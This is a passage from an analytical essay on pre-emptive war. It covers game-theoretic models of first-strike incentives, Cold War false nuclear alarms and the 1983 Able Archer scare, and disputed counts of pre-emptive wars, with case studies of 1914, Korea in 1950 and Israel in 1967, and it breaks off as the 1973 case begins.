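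A later model, in Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2019), raises a more serious doubt. Two countries decide whether to seize more of a disputed territory. If only one does so, the other can concede or fight. Each country's fear increases the other's when war would do fairly little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. When war would be very destructive, a country that expects its rival to advance is better off conceding, so aggression comes from confidence that the other side will concede. Baliga and Sjöström find this consistent with the view of the Cold War as a series of games of chicken.

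That would count heavily against fear as a cause of nuclear war, except that in the model, a country that holds back can avoid war by conceding. A country facing a surprise attack has no such choice. Baliga and Sjöström accept that if the players feared a surprise attack, the combination of a very destructive war and a large first-strike advantage could bring back the spiral of fear. Nuclear rivals may therefore behave like players of chicken through most of a crisis, and only near the end begin to fear that the other will attack out of fear. That is the stage at which Jervis placed pre-emption.

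### When more weapons make peace less secure

*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) shows that when fear is a motive for war, more weapons on both sides may not make peace safer. In the usual account of deterrence they do, because they make war more painful. The paper starts from the observation that most scholars credit nuclear weapons with helping to prevent a direct clash between the superpowers, while many blame the spread of semi-automatic weapons for fuelling civil wars in Africa.

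In their model, two groups choose in each period between peace and attack, and any attack starts a conflict. The value of lasting peace is *V*, of striking first *F*, of a war in which both attack at once *W*, and of being struck first *S*, where *F* > *W* > *S*. When both sides know these values, peace can last if *V* is at least as large as *F*. The size of *S* doesn't affect this condition, because neither side expects to be attacked in a stable peace.

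Now suppose that each side has a very good but slightly imperfect estimate of what peace is worth, and cannot see the other's estimate. Somewhere there is a cut-off below which a side attacks. A side whose estimate falls exactly at the cut-off knows that its rival's is about equally likely to be just above or just below it, so it faces roughly an even chance of attack. It will hold back only if that is the better choice against a coin toss, which means that

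*V* − *F* > *W* − *S*

The left-hand side is what a group gives up by attacking a peaceful rival. The right-hand side is what it saves by attacking a rival that is also attacking, which is the motive for pre-emption. This motive matters however accurate the estimates become. In Schelling's table, where *h* is the value of a successful surprise, the condition reduces to *h* < 0.5. Peace could survive tiny known risks at almost any *h* below 1, but small private doubts make peace much more fragile.

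More weapons on both sides reduce *F*, which makes peace safer. But they may reduce *S* by even more than *W*, and so strengthen the motive to pre-empt. Suppose that lasting peace is worth 10 and that the other values change with the size of the arsenals:

| Weapons on each side | *F* | *W* | *S* | *V* − *F* | *W* − *S* | Does peace survive small doubts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
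| More | 7 | 2 | −2 | 3 | 4 | No |
| Enough to destroy both | −19 | −19.5 | −20 | 29 | 0.5 | Yes |

If greed were the only motive for attacking, the first increase would make a group less likely to attack, because a surprise attack is now worth 7 instead of 8. But peace fails because being caught by surprise has become much worse. Peace returns when the weapons are so destructive that it hardly matters who fires first. Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that weapons of intermediate power can be the most dangerous, particularly those that hurt the victim of a surprise attack far more than the attacker.

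Their result for very destructive weapons depends on the difference between *W* and *S* shrinking to its minimum as arsenals grow. Wohlstetter's argument suggests that it may not. If one side could destroy most of the other's weapons on the ground, being struck first would remain much worse than attacking at the same time, however many warheads both sides had. Large arsenals make peace safer in this model only if neither side can disarm the other.

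By the same reasoning, peace may last between unequal groups where equals would have fought. When one side is much stronger, it has little to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker side has little to gain by launching one. The weaker side must still be able to do enough damage to deter an unprovoked attack. Peacekeepers who arrive late shorten the punishment for starting a war, but they can still help keep the peace because they limit the victim's suffering, which weakens the motive to pre-empt.

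### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

No nuclear war has tested these models, but warning systems have failed in ways that Schelling feared. A land-based Soviet missile would have taken about half an hour to reach the United States. In that time, officials would have had to detect it, decide whether the warning was real, reach the president and pass on any order.

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, displayed a missile drill as a real attack. The screens showed hundreds of Soviet missiles on their way (UPI, 2019). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that the same picture appeared at four command centres, so it did not look like a local fault. Missile crews went on heightened alert, bomber crews ran to their aircraft and at least ten fighters took off. Kimball (2019) of the Arms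 Control Association notes that the emergency command post also took off. Officers then checked directly with the satellites and radars, which had detected no missiles. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), a summary of press coverage from the time, reports that defence officials said they had been sceptical of the alert and had not thought it urgent enough to notify the country's leaders.

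On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced another warning. This time the displays made little sense. According to The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning, June 3, 1980*, they showed two missiles, then none, then 200. Bomber crews still began to board their aircraft. Three days later the computers generated almost the same information. A memorandum in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some crews started their engines, but officers dealt with the warning without calling a conference like the one on 3 June, and the airborne command post stayed where it was.

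The best-known story from these alarms is less certain. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes how President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by telephone of a massive attack and was about to call the president when he heard it was a false alarm. Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980 and puts the number of missiles at 2,200. But General William Odom's notes from the time, made public in 2020, cast doubt on whether the call took place. Brzezinski may have conflated two alarms.

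After the June alarms, Defence Secretary Harold Brown told Carter in a memo that the automated parts of the system would occasionally produce misleading warnings. According to Time magazine, he also insisted that nobody would take an irretrievable step on ambiguous computer information. The record of these alarms supports him, since people compared one source with another and the bombers could prepare for take-off without committing anyone to war. But none of the alarms came during a grave crisis, when officials would have found an attack easier to believe in. A rival who saw American crews starting their engines also could not have known why.

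### The autumn of 1983

Relations were far worse in September 1983. Soviet forces had just shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and NATO was about to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe. The head of Soviet missile defence called those missiles a "cocked pistol to Moscow's temple". Late that month a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to assess the alarm and no certain way to check it. He judged it false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) credits him alone with preventing a retaliatory launch. That is hard to establish, because his superiors would still have had to order one.

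The second incident arose from a NATO exercise rather than a malfunction. From 7 to 11 November NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the move from conventional to nuclear war. In that year's script, Soviet forces crossed into West Germany and used chemical weapons, and the exercise ended with NATO launching an all-out nuclear attack. Soviet war plans treated exercises as a possible cover for an offensive, and Moscow had used one that way before invading Czechoslovakia in 1968.

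*Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets* (Jones and Hoffman, 2021) reports from American intelligence records that the Soviet Union put fighter-bombers in East Germany on 24-hour alert, loaded them with nuclear bombs and prepared for the bombs' immediate use. The CIA's *Comments on Memorandum of Lieutenant General Perroots* called the alert abnormally high for a response to a routine exercise.

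Leonard Perroots, who was in charge of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of increased Soviet readiness and advised against raising the alert of American forces in return. He learned how far the Soviet preparations had gone only after the exercise. In his *End of Tour Report Addendum* (1989), he called the context of the exercise relatively benign but wondered what would have happened if his side had begun to prepare its own forces instead of waiting. He was no longer certain that he would have given the same advice if he had known more. His memorandum prompted a study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. Insider's *A NATO war game had the Soviet Union readying for nuclear war* (2021) quotes the board's finding that the officers had acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance". The board concluded in 1990 that Washington might have unintentionally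 placed relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger".

Several historians, including Mark Kramer, Gordon Barrass, Raymond Garthoff, Beatrice Heuser and Vojtech Mastny, doubt that Moscow came close to striking. Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* makes the most detailed case, using archives from across the former Warsaw Pact. It traces most of the evidence for a near miss to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. Gordievsky recalled urgent telegrams from Moscow on 8 or 9 November which suggested that the countdown to a nuclear attack might have begun. He connected them with RYaN, a Soviet project to detect preparations for a surprise attack. But the documents he smuggled out show only that the project existed, and none connects it with Able Archer.

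Miles finds that RYaN was not developed enough in 1983 to raise an alarm. It was a research project meant to use computers to combine hundreds of signs of war, such as full car parks at the White House and the mass slaughter of livestock. Its designers did not settle the list of 292 indicators until 1986. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told his East German counterparts that the fundamental decisions about the project had not yet been made.

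The exercise also did not take the Warsaw Pact by surprise. East German officers knew the script in advance and told their superiors that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. A spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war, and Soviet officers were listening to the channels on which an order to release nuclear weapons would have come. Reagan, his vice-president and the Joint Chiefs of Staff stayed out of the exercise so that Moscow would not misread it. A pre-emptive strike would have required the Politburo's approval, but at its next meeting, on 15 November, the Politburo discussed domestic affairs. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said that the exercise had never come before it.

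The air alert is harder for the doubters to explain. Miles argued in War on the Rocks in 2021 that the evidence did not prove that aircraft stood ready with live nuclear weapons, and that an alert during a major NATO exercise did not prove a near miss. In 2024 an American appeals court upheld the CIA's refusal to release Perroots's memorandum, and the State Department then reissued its official history without the Able Archer records. The National Security Archive, a research group that seeks the release of government documents, published copies of those records in November 2025. Much of the Soviet record is still closed, and former Soviet officials may have reasons to remember themselves as calm.

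Still, American reports about aircraft on an airfield are weaker evidence of what Soviet leaders believed than records from their own side, and Miles's case that they never considered a strike is stronger. It is more defensible to claim that one side's exercise put some of the other side's forces on alert, which is the kind of response that Schelling's multiplier requires. Perroots chose not to respond in turn. If he had responded, Soviet commanders might have gone further, but their leaders also feared starting a war by mistake. In June 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, told a former American ambassador that war might come through miscalculation, and called this danger a common foe. A leader who believed this had reason to doubt a warning of attack as well as to fear it.

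## The case that pre-emptive wars almost never happen

Mutual fear seldom ends in war, possibly because leaders know about the danger, as Andropov's worry about miscalculation suggests, and try to avoid it. Dan Reiter made that argument in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995). The "myth" is that any small incident might start a war when frightened, well-armed states are in a crisis. Reiter searched the wars since 1815 for those in which the attacker acted mainly because it expected to be attacked very soon. According to RAND, he found three: the First World War, China's attack on United Nations forces in Korea in 1950, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

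Some scholars would remove the First World War from Reiter's list because, they argue, the great powers acted more to keep promises to their allies than to strike first. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera thinks the list is too short. He also argues that the pre-emptive wars that did happen were devastating and might well be repeated.

Pre-emptive wars would still be rare if the count were off by a few cases. A standard academic database counts 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997. Three is just under 4 per cent of that total, and even six would be less than 8 per cent. But Van Evera's point about severity holds whatever the percentage, since one of the three was the First World War.

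### A count that seems to disagree

Lindley (2006) gives a much higher figure in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*. He estimates that between 19 and 33 per cent of those 79 wars were pre-emptive or preventive, and settles on 29 per cent. Lindley wanted to inform a legal debate. International law rests partly on what states customarily do, and he found that nobody had measured how often they fight these two types of war.

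He did not study the wars one by one. He combined a database that records which side made the first attack in strength with another that records which states were "revisionist", meaning that they sought to overturn the existing state of affairs. He treated all the others as status quo powers, which are content unless someone provokes them. If a status quo power attacks a revisionist, Lindley reasons, it probably did not want a war and felt compelled to start one. The 79 wars divide as follows:

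| Who attacked whom | Wars | Lindley's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Revisionist attacked status quo power | 53 | Neither pre-emptive nor preventive |
| Status quo power attacked revisionist | 15 | Pre-emptive or preventive |
| Revisionist attacked revisionist | 9 | Unclear |
| Status quo power attacked status quo power | 2 | Probably pre-emptive or preventive |

The 15 wars in the second row give the lower figure of 19 per cent. Adding the 11 doubtful wars gives the upper figure of 33 per cent.

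To decide how many of the doubtful wars to include, Lindley compared the strength of the two sides, using an index of population, industry and military resources. He assumed that an ambitious state can choose a moment when it is stronger, while a frightened one often cannot. Revisionists that attacked status quo powers had on average 70 per cent of the two sides' combined strength, while status quo powers that attacked revisionists had 45 per cent. In the 11 doubtful wars, the attacker's average share works out at about 52 per cent, which is closer to the figure for status quo powers. Lindley infers that about eight of the 11 belong with the frightened states, which brings that group to 23 wars, or 29 per cent.

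That last step is weak because nine of the 11 wars were between two revisionists, and an average of 52 per cent would also be expected if ambitious states of similar strength had simply fought each other. Lindley himself calls the figures suggestive rather than definitive. Even the lower estimate includes some odd cases, such as the Vietnam War, which counts as pre-emptive or preventive because the databases list the United States as the attacker and North Vietnam as the revisionist. Lindley doubts that many analysts would agree, but he left the entry alone to avoid being accused of adjusting the data to suit his argument.

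A bigger problem for studying pre-emption is that the databases don't record how soon the attacker expected the threat. Lindley acknowledges that he therefore cannot separate a state that attacks because it expects an invasion next week from one that attacks because it fears its rival's strength in ten years.

Lindley's count is therefore compatible with Reiter's if most of the wars he counted were preventive. Other evidence suggests they were. RAND lists eight wars between major powers since 1792 in which the attacker wanted to prevent its own relative decline. The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

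Lindley's table also gives a rough count of the kind of war that worried Schelling, in which neither side wants anything except to be safe. Such wars should appear in the last row, where one status quo power attacks another, and that row contains only two. Lindley finds them mysterious and suggests that the attacker must have misread its victim's intentions. There may have been more, because the labels are crude and a state with ambitions can still prefer peace at the moment it attacks. But almost all the wars in the table involved at least one state that wanted to change something, so fear is rarely needed as the whole explanation.

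### Why governments hold back

Reiter's explanation, as RAND summarises it, is that political leaders and military planners know a crisis may create pressure to strike first, so they use diplomacy to avoid wars they would rather not fight. This requires governments to resist the pressure when it comes, which they might do for several reasons.

One reason pre-emptive wars are rare is doubt about what the other side is doing. The political scientist Richard Betts, whose essay *Striking First: A History of Thankfully Lost Opportunities* (2003) cites Reiter's three cases, argues that a government can rarely be sure whether its rival is preparing to attack or taking precautions out of fear. In Schelling's models, uncertainty about a rival makes fear dangerous. Betts thinks it more often makes governments wait, because the harm from starting a war is certain and the enemy's attack is not. The two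 views are consistent if the doubt is large enough. With the numbers in Schelling's original table, a side should attack only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so, and an ambiguous troop movement will seldom justify that much confidence.

Waiting also gives a conflict time to cool. Some American officials and politicians argued for attacking the Soviet Union in the early 1950s, when many in the West thought Stalin was as dangerous as Hitler. Stalin died within a few years. In the 1960s others considered destroying China's nuclear facilities, but by the early 1970s China was a tacit ally against Moscow. These were proposals for preventive war, where there are years for circumstances to change. A government that expects an attack within days has less reason to hope for a change of leader or alliance, although it may still hope the other side will back down.

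Attacking first also has political disadvantages. RAND observes that a state that does so, even for defensive reasons, may look reckless, find it harder to gain allies and provoke others to combine against it. These disadvantages are greater when outsiders do not see the threat as serious, and a successful first strike destroys the best evidence that the threat was serious. Many governments therefore prefer to let the other side attack first. Israel accepted a considerable military disadvantage for political reasons when it decided not to strike first in 1973. Even in 1914, when European leaders overestimated the benefits of attacking first, the political disadvantages weighed against doing so until the end of the crisis.

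International law seems to have little direct effect. Betts knows of no case in which a government thought war was strategically necessary but refrained because the law forbade it. In his view, governments decide what they need to do and then find a lawyer to defend it. The reactions of allies, voters and other states are more likely to restrain them, and those reactions may depend partly on whether the attack looks lawful.

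A threatened government can also respond without attacking, by putting its forces on alert, mobilising them or moving them to where they will make an attack less attractive. In late 1994, when Iraqi troops made threatening movements towards Kuwait, the United States rushed forces to the Persian Gulf. RAND calls this "preemptive deterrence". As with Schelling's bombers, the rival may mistake such measures for preparations to attack. But unlike an air strike, they leave both sides time to find out what the other intends.

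Sometimes, however, a government fails to pre-empt because it does not know that an attack is coming. RAND points out that leaders who plan aggression usually try to hide it to surprise their victims. If American forces had found the Japanese aircraft carriers on their way to Pearl Harbor in 1941, Betts writes, it would have been reasonable to attack them. Cases like this help explain why pre-emptive wars are rare, but they are not evidence that a government would have shown restraint if it had been warned.

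### When no settlement is safe from a first strike

There is also a theoretical reason to expect pre-emptive wars to be uncommon, even if leaders are not especially prudent. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war is costly, both sides would be better off if they could agree beforehand on whatever result the war would produce. Explaining a war therefore requires showing what stops them from reaching such an agreement or keeping it.

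With pre-emption, the obstacle to peace is that neither side can trust the other to keep its word. Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to kill the other by stealth, but prefers both living in peace to a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can convincingly promise not to shoot the other in the back. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which a gunslinger who is betrayed may not live to retaliate.

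To find out when states are in this position, suppose that A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each, and that the winner of a war would take all of it. Let *f* be A's chance of winning if A strikes first, and *s* its chance if B strikes first. A war costs A *a* and B *b*, in the same units as the territory's value. A peaceful settlement would give A a share *x* and B the rest.

If A attacks, it can expect *f* − *a*. It will keep to the settlement only if

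*x* > *f* − *a*

If B attacks, A wins with probability *s*, so B wins with probability 1 − *s* and can expect 1 − *s* − *b*. B will keep to the settlement only if 1 − *x* is larger than that, which means that

*x* < *s* + *b*

Both conditions can hold only if *f* − *a* is less than *s* + *b*. Rearranged, this is

*f* − *s* < *a* + *b*

The left-hand side is the first-strike advantage, measured as the difference that striking first makes to A's chance of winning. The right-hand side is the combined cost of war. When the advantage is smaller than the cost, there are settlements that both sides prefer to war and that neither has a reason to break by attacking. These settlements make up the bargaining range, which disappears when the advantage is larger than the cost.

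Suppose that war would cost each side 0.15:

| A's chance if it strikes first | A's chance if B strikes first | A must get more than | B will let A have less than | Width of the bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.45 | None |

In the first row, it makes no difference who strikes first, and almost any roughly equal division will keep the peace. In the second, only divisions close to half and half will keep it. In the last row, no division will, because A will attack unless it gets more than 0.55 of the territory, and B will attack unless A gets less than 0.45. Both would still prefer an equal division to a war in which they attacked at the same moment, but either would do better to attack if it expected the other to respect the agreement.

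Fearon doubts that states are often in the last row. If they were, their leaders would have to believe that one side would always attack, however they resolved their disagreements. War could then start without a crisis. Even the leaders of 1914 did not believe this, and it would have been strange if they had, since they had been at peace with the same weapons before July. They began to worry about who would strike first only late in the crisis. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a short teaching summary, also concludes that first-strike advantages rarely exceed the costs of war, so pre-emptive wars should be rare.

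The condition is especially hard to meet when war would be very destructive. The difference between two probabilities cannot be more than 1, so if the combined costs of a war exceed the value of what the two sides are fighting over, there is always some settlement that neither would gain by breaking. The costs of all-out nuclear war would normally exceed that value easily. The exception is a first strike that could disarm the victim, because it would raise the attacker's chance of winning and cut the cost of attacking. If each side could do this to the other, the left-hand side of the condition would approach 1 and the right-hand side would approach zero. A second-strike force prevents this by keeping the cost high whoever attacks.

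Fearon argues that if moving first reduces the attacker's losses without improving its chance of winning, the bargaining range shrinks but does not disappear. An offensive technology may even widen the range if it makes both total victory and total defeat more likely, because states that care most about survival would then fear war more, whichever side began it.

### How a first-strike advantage can cause other wars

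A first-strike advantage too small to cause a pre-emptive war can still make war more likely, because it narrows the bargaining range and leaves less room for the ordinary mistakes and disagreements of diplomacy. Fearon thinks this is the more important effect of first-strike advantages.

Suppose each side in the example above overestimates its chance of winning by 0.06. A now demands 0.06 more and B will concede 0.06 less, so the range of acceptable deals shrinks by 0.12. If striking first brings no advantage, the range falls from 0.30 to 0.18 and a deal is still possible. If striking first does bring an advantage, with chances of 0.6 and 0.4, the range was already only 0.10, and it vanishes. A historian would probably attribute the war to overconfidence, even though the same overconfidence would have left room for a deal if neither side could have gained by striking first.

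Public threats can have a similar effect. A government may show that it is serious by mobilising troops or making promises that would be embarrassing to break, which makes it harder to compromise later. Fearon argues that in 1914 Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia needed only a few such steps to commit themselves to war, because they believed that striking first mattered so much. If they had thought that defence had the advantage, there would have been more settlements that all of them preferred to fighting, and the same steps might have left some of those settlements possible.

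A valuable first strike can also make it risky for a state to tell the truth about its strength. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its leaders knew much more than the Russians did about how well the Japanese army could fight. Most historians who have studied the case think Japan would have compromised if Russia had been willing to. Russia might have made a better offer if it had understood its own weakness. But the Russians had no reason to believe claims alone about Japanese strength, and explaining how it planned to win would have made Japan less likely to win. RAND lists the war as preventive, so a count of pre-emptive wars leaves it out, even though the value of surprise was one of the obstacles to a deal.

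First-strike advantages may have contributed to more wars than the few that were pre-emptive, but it is hard to establish how often they have mattered in this indirect way.

### What the bargaining argument leaves out

Fearon's condition is a test of whether a side would attack a rival it expected to hold back. It does not cover a stag hunt like that of Schelling's householder and burglar, which Fearon discusses only briefly. He thinks two states could easily solve it by talking, and he cites the political scientist Robert Powell, who argued in 1989 that no spiral of reciprocal fear exists between rational adversaries.

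The later models of Baliga and Sjöström and of Chassang and Padro i Miquel make this look too optimistic, because in both of them private doubts can make peaceful rivals arm or attack. The second row of the table shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that A and B divide the territory equally, so that peace is worth 0.5 to each. The other outcomes are then worth:

| What happens | Value to A |
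|---|---|
| A attacks and B holds back | 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45 |
| Both attack at once, with even chances | 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 |
| A holds back and B attacks | 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 |

Fearon's condition holds, because A loses 0.05 by attacking a peaceful rival. But if B is going to attack, A gains 0.10 by attacking too. In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's analysis, peace survives small private doubts only if the loss is larger than the gain, and here it is smaller. For two equal sides that divide the territory equally, the first-strike advantage would have to be less than half the combined cost of war, rather than less than the full cost. With costs of 0.15 each, the limit falls from 0.30 to 0.15.

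Pre-emptive war is therefore possible over a wider range of conditions than Fearon allows, which makes its rarity more informative. If states had often faced first-strike advantages between the two limits, and had been as uncertain about each other as the later models assume, there should have been more pre-emptive wars. Either large first-strike advantages have been unusual, or governments have been better at reassuring each other than those models imply, but we can't tell which from the number of wars alone.

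### What a low count can show

Reiter measured the share of wars that began with pre-emption, but a government in a crisis needs to know how often crises end in pre-emption when both sides have a strong incentive to strike first. Three pre-emptive wars since 1815 would be a reassuring rate of 1 per cent if there had been 300 such crises, but the rate would be 30 per cent if there had been only ten.

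Nobody knows how many crises have given a state reason to fear a surprise attack. One of the databases that Lindley used lists about 2,300 disputes in which a state threatened, displayed or used force, but such acts do not necessarily create that fear. To identify the relevant crises, researchers would have to establish what each side thought it could gain by striking first and how soon it expected an attack. Israel believed that an Arab attack was imminent in both 1967 and 1973, but struck first only in 1967. Two cases are too few to give a rate, but they show that pre-emption can look much more common when one counts crises instead of wars.

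In some crises, states had an incentive to strike first and none did. Betts says the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Strategic Air Command was on hair-trigger alert, could have turned out like 1914 or worse. RAND studied 12 cases since 1945 in which a government launched a pre-emptive or preventive attack or considered doing so. In four, the government held back. But RAND chose the cases for their relevance to American policy, and warns against using them to estimate how often states strike first.

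The lists of wars also have gaps. The database behind Lindley's count includes only wars that caused more than a thousand battle casualties. A very effective first strike might leave its victim unable or unwilling to fight back, and so never become a war. Covert attacks that stayed secret are missing too.

Pre-emptive wars may also be rare because governments fear them and try to prevent them. During the Cold War, American strategists judged new weapons partly by whether they would give either side a reason to strike first, and both superpowers built second-strike forces. If these precautions worked, the absence of a pre-emptive war is no reason to abandon them. Reiter's own explanation implies the same, because the leaders he describes avoid war by recognising the danger and acting on it. Leaders who concluded from his article that there was nothing to worry about would lose that protection.

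This objection has limits, because pre-emptive wars were already rare before Schelling, Wohlstetter and their colleagues did their work in the 1950s. Only one of Reiter's three cases, the First World War, comes from the 130 years before 1945. Nuclear precautions cannot explain why the nineteenth century had none. There must have been a more general reason, such as the heavy losses war brings, the political damage of starting one or the difficulty of gaining a decisive advantage by surprise. If those conditions still hold for most states, pre-emptive wars between them should remain rare even without special precautions.

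This conclusion is harder to extend to nuclear powers. No two states with large nuclear arsenals have ever fought a major war against each other, so there are no such wars to classify as pre-emptive or anything else. Instead, we have about seventy years in which the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, could have fought one and did not. If the risk of war had been 4 per cent a year, the chance of getting through those years safely would have been only about 6 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it would have been about even. The record is therefore fairly good evidence against a risk of 4 per cent, but it can hardly rule out a risk of 1 per cent, which, if it continued, would make a nuclear war more likely than not within the next seventy years.

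## Which wars were pre-emptive

Reiter lists three pre-emptive wars, but each classification depends on a judgement about motive, and two of the three are open to dispute. A war belongs on the list if the leaders who started it expected an attack within weeks, thought they would do better by striking first, and went to war when they did for that reason. Some leaders who expect an attack and see an advantage in striking first want the war anyway, while others still decide to wait, as Israel's did in 1973.

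### Germany in 1914

By 31 July 1914 German leaders expected to be at war with Russia within days, and they thought speed would decide the result. Their army planned to send most of its strength against France, win there in about six weeks, and then move east by rail before Russia's larger but slower army was ready. Once Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, each day that Germany waited reduced the head start its plan depended on.

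The plan also required German troops to seize Liège, a Belgian fortress city that controlled the railways to the west, within days of mobilising. So Germany, unlike Russia, could not mobilise its army and then keep it on its own soil for weeks while diplomats talked. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France two days later, although the French government had pulled its troops back ten kilometres from the border to avoid an incident.

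Russian leaders felt a similar pressure. On 30 July the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, persuaded the Tsar that war had become unavoidable and that Russia must not be caught unprepared. Betts regards 1914 as the clearest warning against pre-emption. He argues that once one power began to mobilise, the others had to follow or risk either being struck first or deserting their allies.

In the 1980s the political scientists Stephen Van Evera and Jack Snyder traced much of this pressure to what Van Evera called the "cult of the offensive". European armies glorified attack and expected short wars, even though machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders the advantage. On this account, the generals hurried because they mistakenly believed that attackers had the advantage. Fearon cites both scholars when he introduces the broader claim that offensive advantages cause war, for which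 he finds mixed support.

Even if the cult of the offensive existed, we could not infer from it whether Germany's motive was pre-emptive or preventive. Van Evera argued that a belief in easy conquest also encourages preventive war, since a state has more to fear from a neighbour that is growing stronger if that neighbour will soon be able to overrun it.

There is good evidence that Germany had a preventive motive. At a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912, the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, said that war was unavoidable and the sooner it came the better. According to the foreign secretary's later account, Moltke urged him in the spring of 1914 to bring on a war before Russia finished rearming in two or three years. On 5 and 6 July the Kaiser and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, knowing that this might mean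 war with Russia. Russia's general mobilisation was still more than three weeks away, and nobody in Berlin expected an imminent attack.

The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders wanted a war to expand their power. Others think they were gambling that Russia would back down. The political scientist Keir Lieber argued in 2007 that Germany's leaders did not believe in a quick and easy victory, which would remove much of the basis for the cult of the offensive. Years before the war, Moltke had warned the Kaiser to expect a long and exhausting struggle with France. But a general who expects a long war can still believe that losing the first week would make it unwinnable.

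Fear of being too late explains Germany's haste in the last few days before the war better than its decision to risk war at the beginning of July 1914. On the night of 29 July Bethmann Hollweg was still urging Vienna to halt its troops at Belgrade and negotiate, and Russia's mobilisation cut that effort short. But Russia was responding to an Austrian attack on Serbia that Berlin had encouraged. Germany's war counts as pre-emptive if the motive only has to explain why war began on 1 August, but probably not if it has to explain why Germany was willing to fight at all.

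### China in Korea, 1950

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and American forces led a United Nations army to the South's defence. In early October they crossed the 38th parallel, the old border, and advanced towards the Yalu River, which separates Korea from China. China's premier, Zhou Enlai, had warned through the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops entered the North. Chinese troops began to cross the Yalu in secret on 19 October, and by the end of the year they had driven the UN forces out of North Korea.

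Beijing had reasons to be afraid. Manchuria, just across the Yalu, held much of China's heavy industry, and the United States had sent a fleet into the Taiwan Strait, which kept the Communists from finishing their civil war. Washington had first said it was fighting only to restore the old border but abandoned that limit after a victory in September, so a promise to stop at the Yalu was hard to believe.

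But Mao Zedong probably did not expect an invasion within weeks. In a telegram to Zhou on 13 October, he argued that if the Americans reached the Yalu, they would tie down China's army in the north-east and control the electricity supply of southern Manchuria. Both are problems of living beside a hostile army for years. Mao also had motives beyond defence. China had begun to mass troops in Manchuria in July, when North Korea was still winning, and the historian Chen Jian argues that Mao saw the war as a chance to advance revolution at home and in Asia.

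Betts thinks American forces would almost certainly not have attacked China after reaching the river, so the case is at best an example of mistaken pre-emption.

China did see a large advantage in moving first. Its army had few aircraft and little heavy artillery, and it could fight much better against scattered columns in the mountains than against an enemy dug in along the border. To preserve surprise, its soldiers marched at night and hid during the day. So China had a deadline for attacking, as Israel did at Osirak, but most of the danger it wanted to avoid would come after that deadline. China was also joining a war that was already four months old, so Korea counts as a pre-emptive war only if the fighting between China and the United States is treated as a new war.

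### Israel in 1967

In May 1967 Egypt moved its army into the Sinai after a false Soviet report that Israel was massing troops against Syria. It then expelled UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel called up its reserves. Betts says it could not keep them mobilised for long without risking economic collapse, because the soldiers were also its workforce.

The Israeli and Egyptian air forces were both vulnerable on the ground. According to RAND, Prime Minister Levi Eshkol thought the first five minutes would decide a war and that the only question was which side would attack the other's airfields first. The CIA thought less depended on who struck first. It estimated in late May that Israel could control the air over the Sinai within 24 hours if it struck first, and within two or three days if Egypt did.

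It is less clear whether Egypt meant to attack. Its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, told the UN Secretary-General that he would not strike first, and RAND notes that Israel's former prime minister David Ben-Gurion believed Nasser wanted to avoid war. But Egyptian commanders had prepared an air attack for late May, which Nasser called off. Betts thinks the circumstantial evidence of an Arab attack was about as good as such evidence ever gets.

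Israel had another motive. Its leaders disliked an American plan to reopen the Straits with an international fleet, partly because it would not have restored Israel's ability to deter its neighbours. Still, Eshkol held the army back for more than two weeks while he looked for a diplomatic solution. The cabinet voted for war on 4 June, after the United States had softened its opposition and Moshe Dayan, who favoured immediate action, had become defence minister. The timing of the attack would be hard to explain without the Egyptian army on the border and the fear of losing the first air battle.

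### Israel in October 1973

Six years later Israeli leaders had a much clearer warning and did not strike. For most of that time their intelligence officers had considered war improbable. They thought that Egypt was preparing for an annual exercise and that Syria was preparing because it feared an Israeli attack, since Israeli fighters had recently shot down several Syrian planes. A well-placed Egyptian source then warned on 4 October that war was imminent, and at midnight on 5 October that the attack would come the next day before dark.

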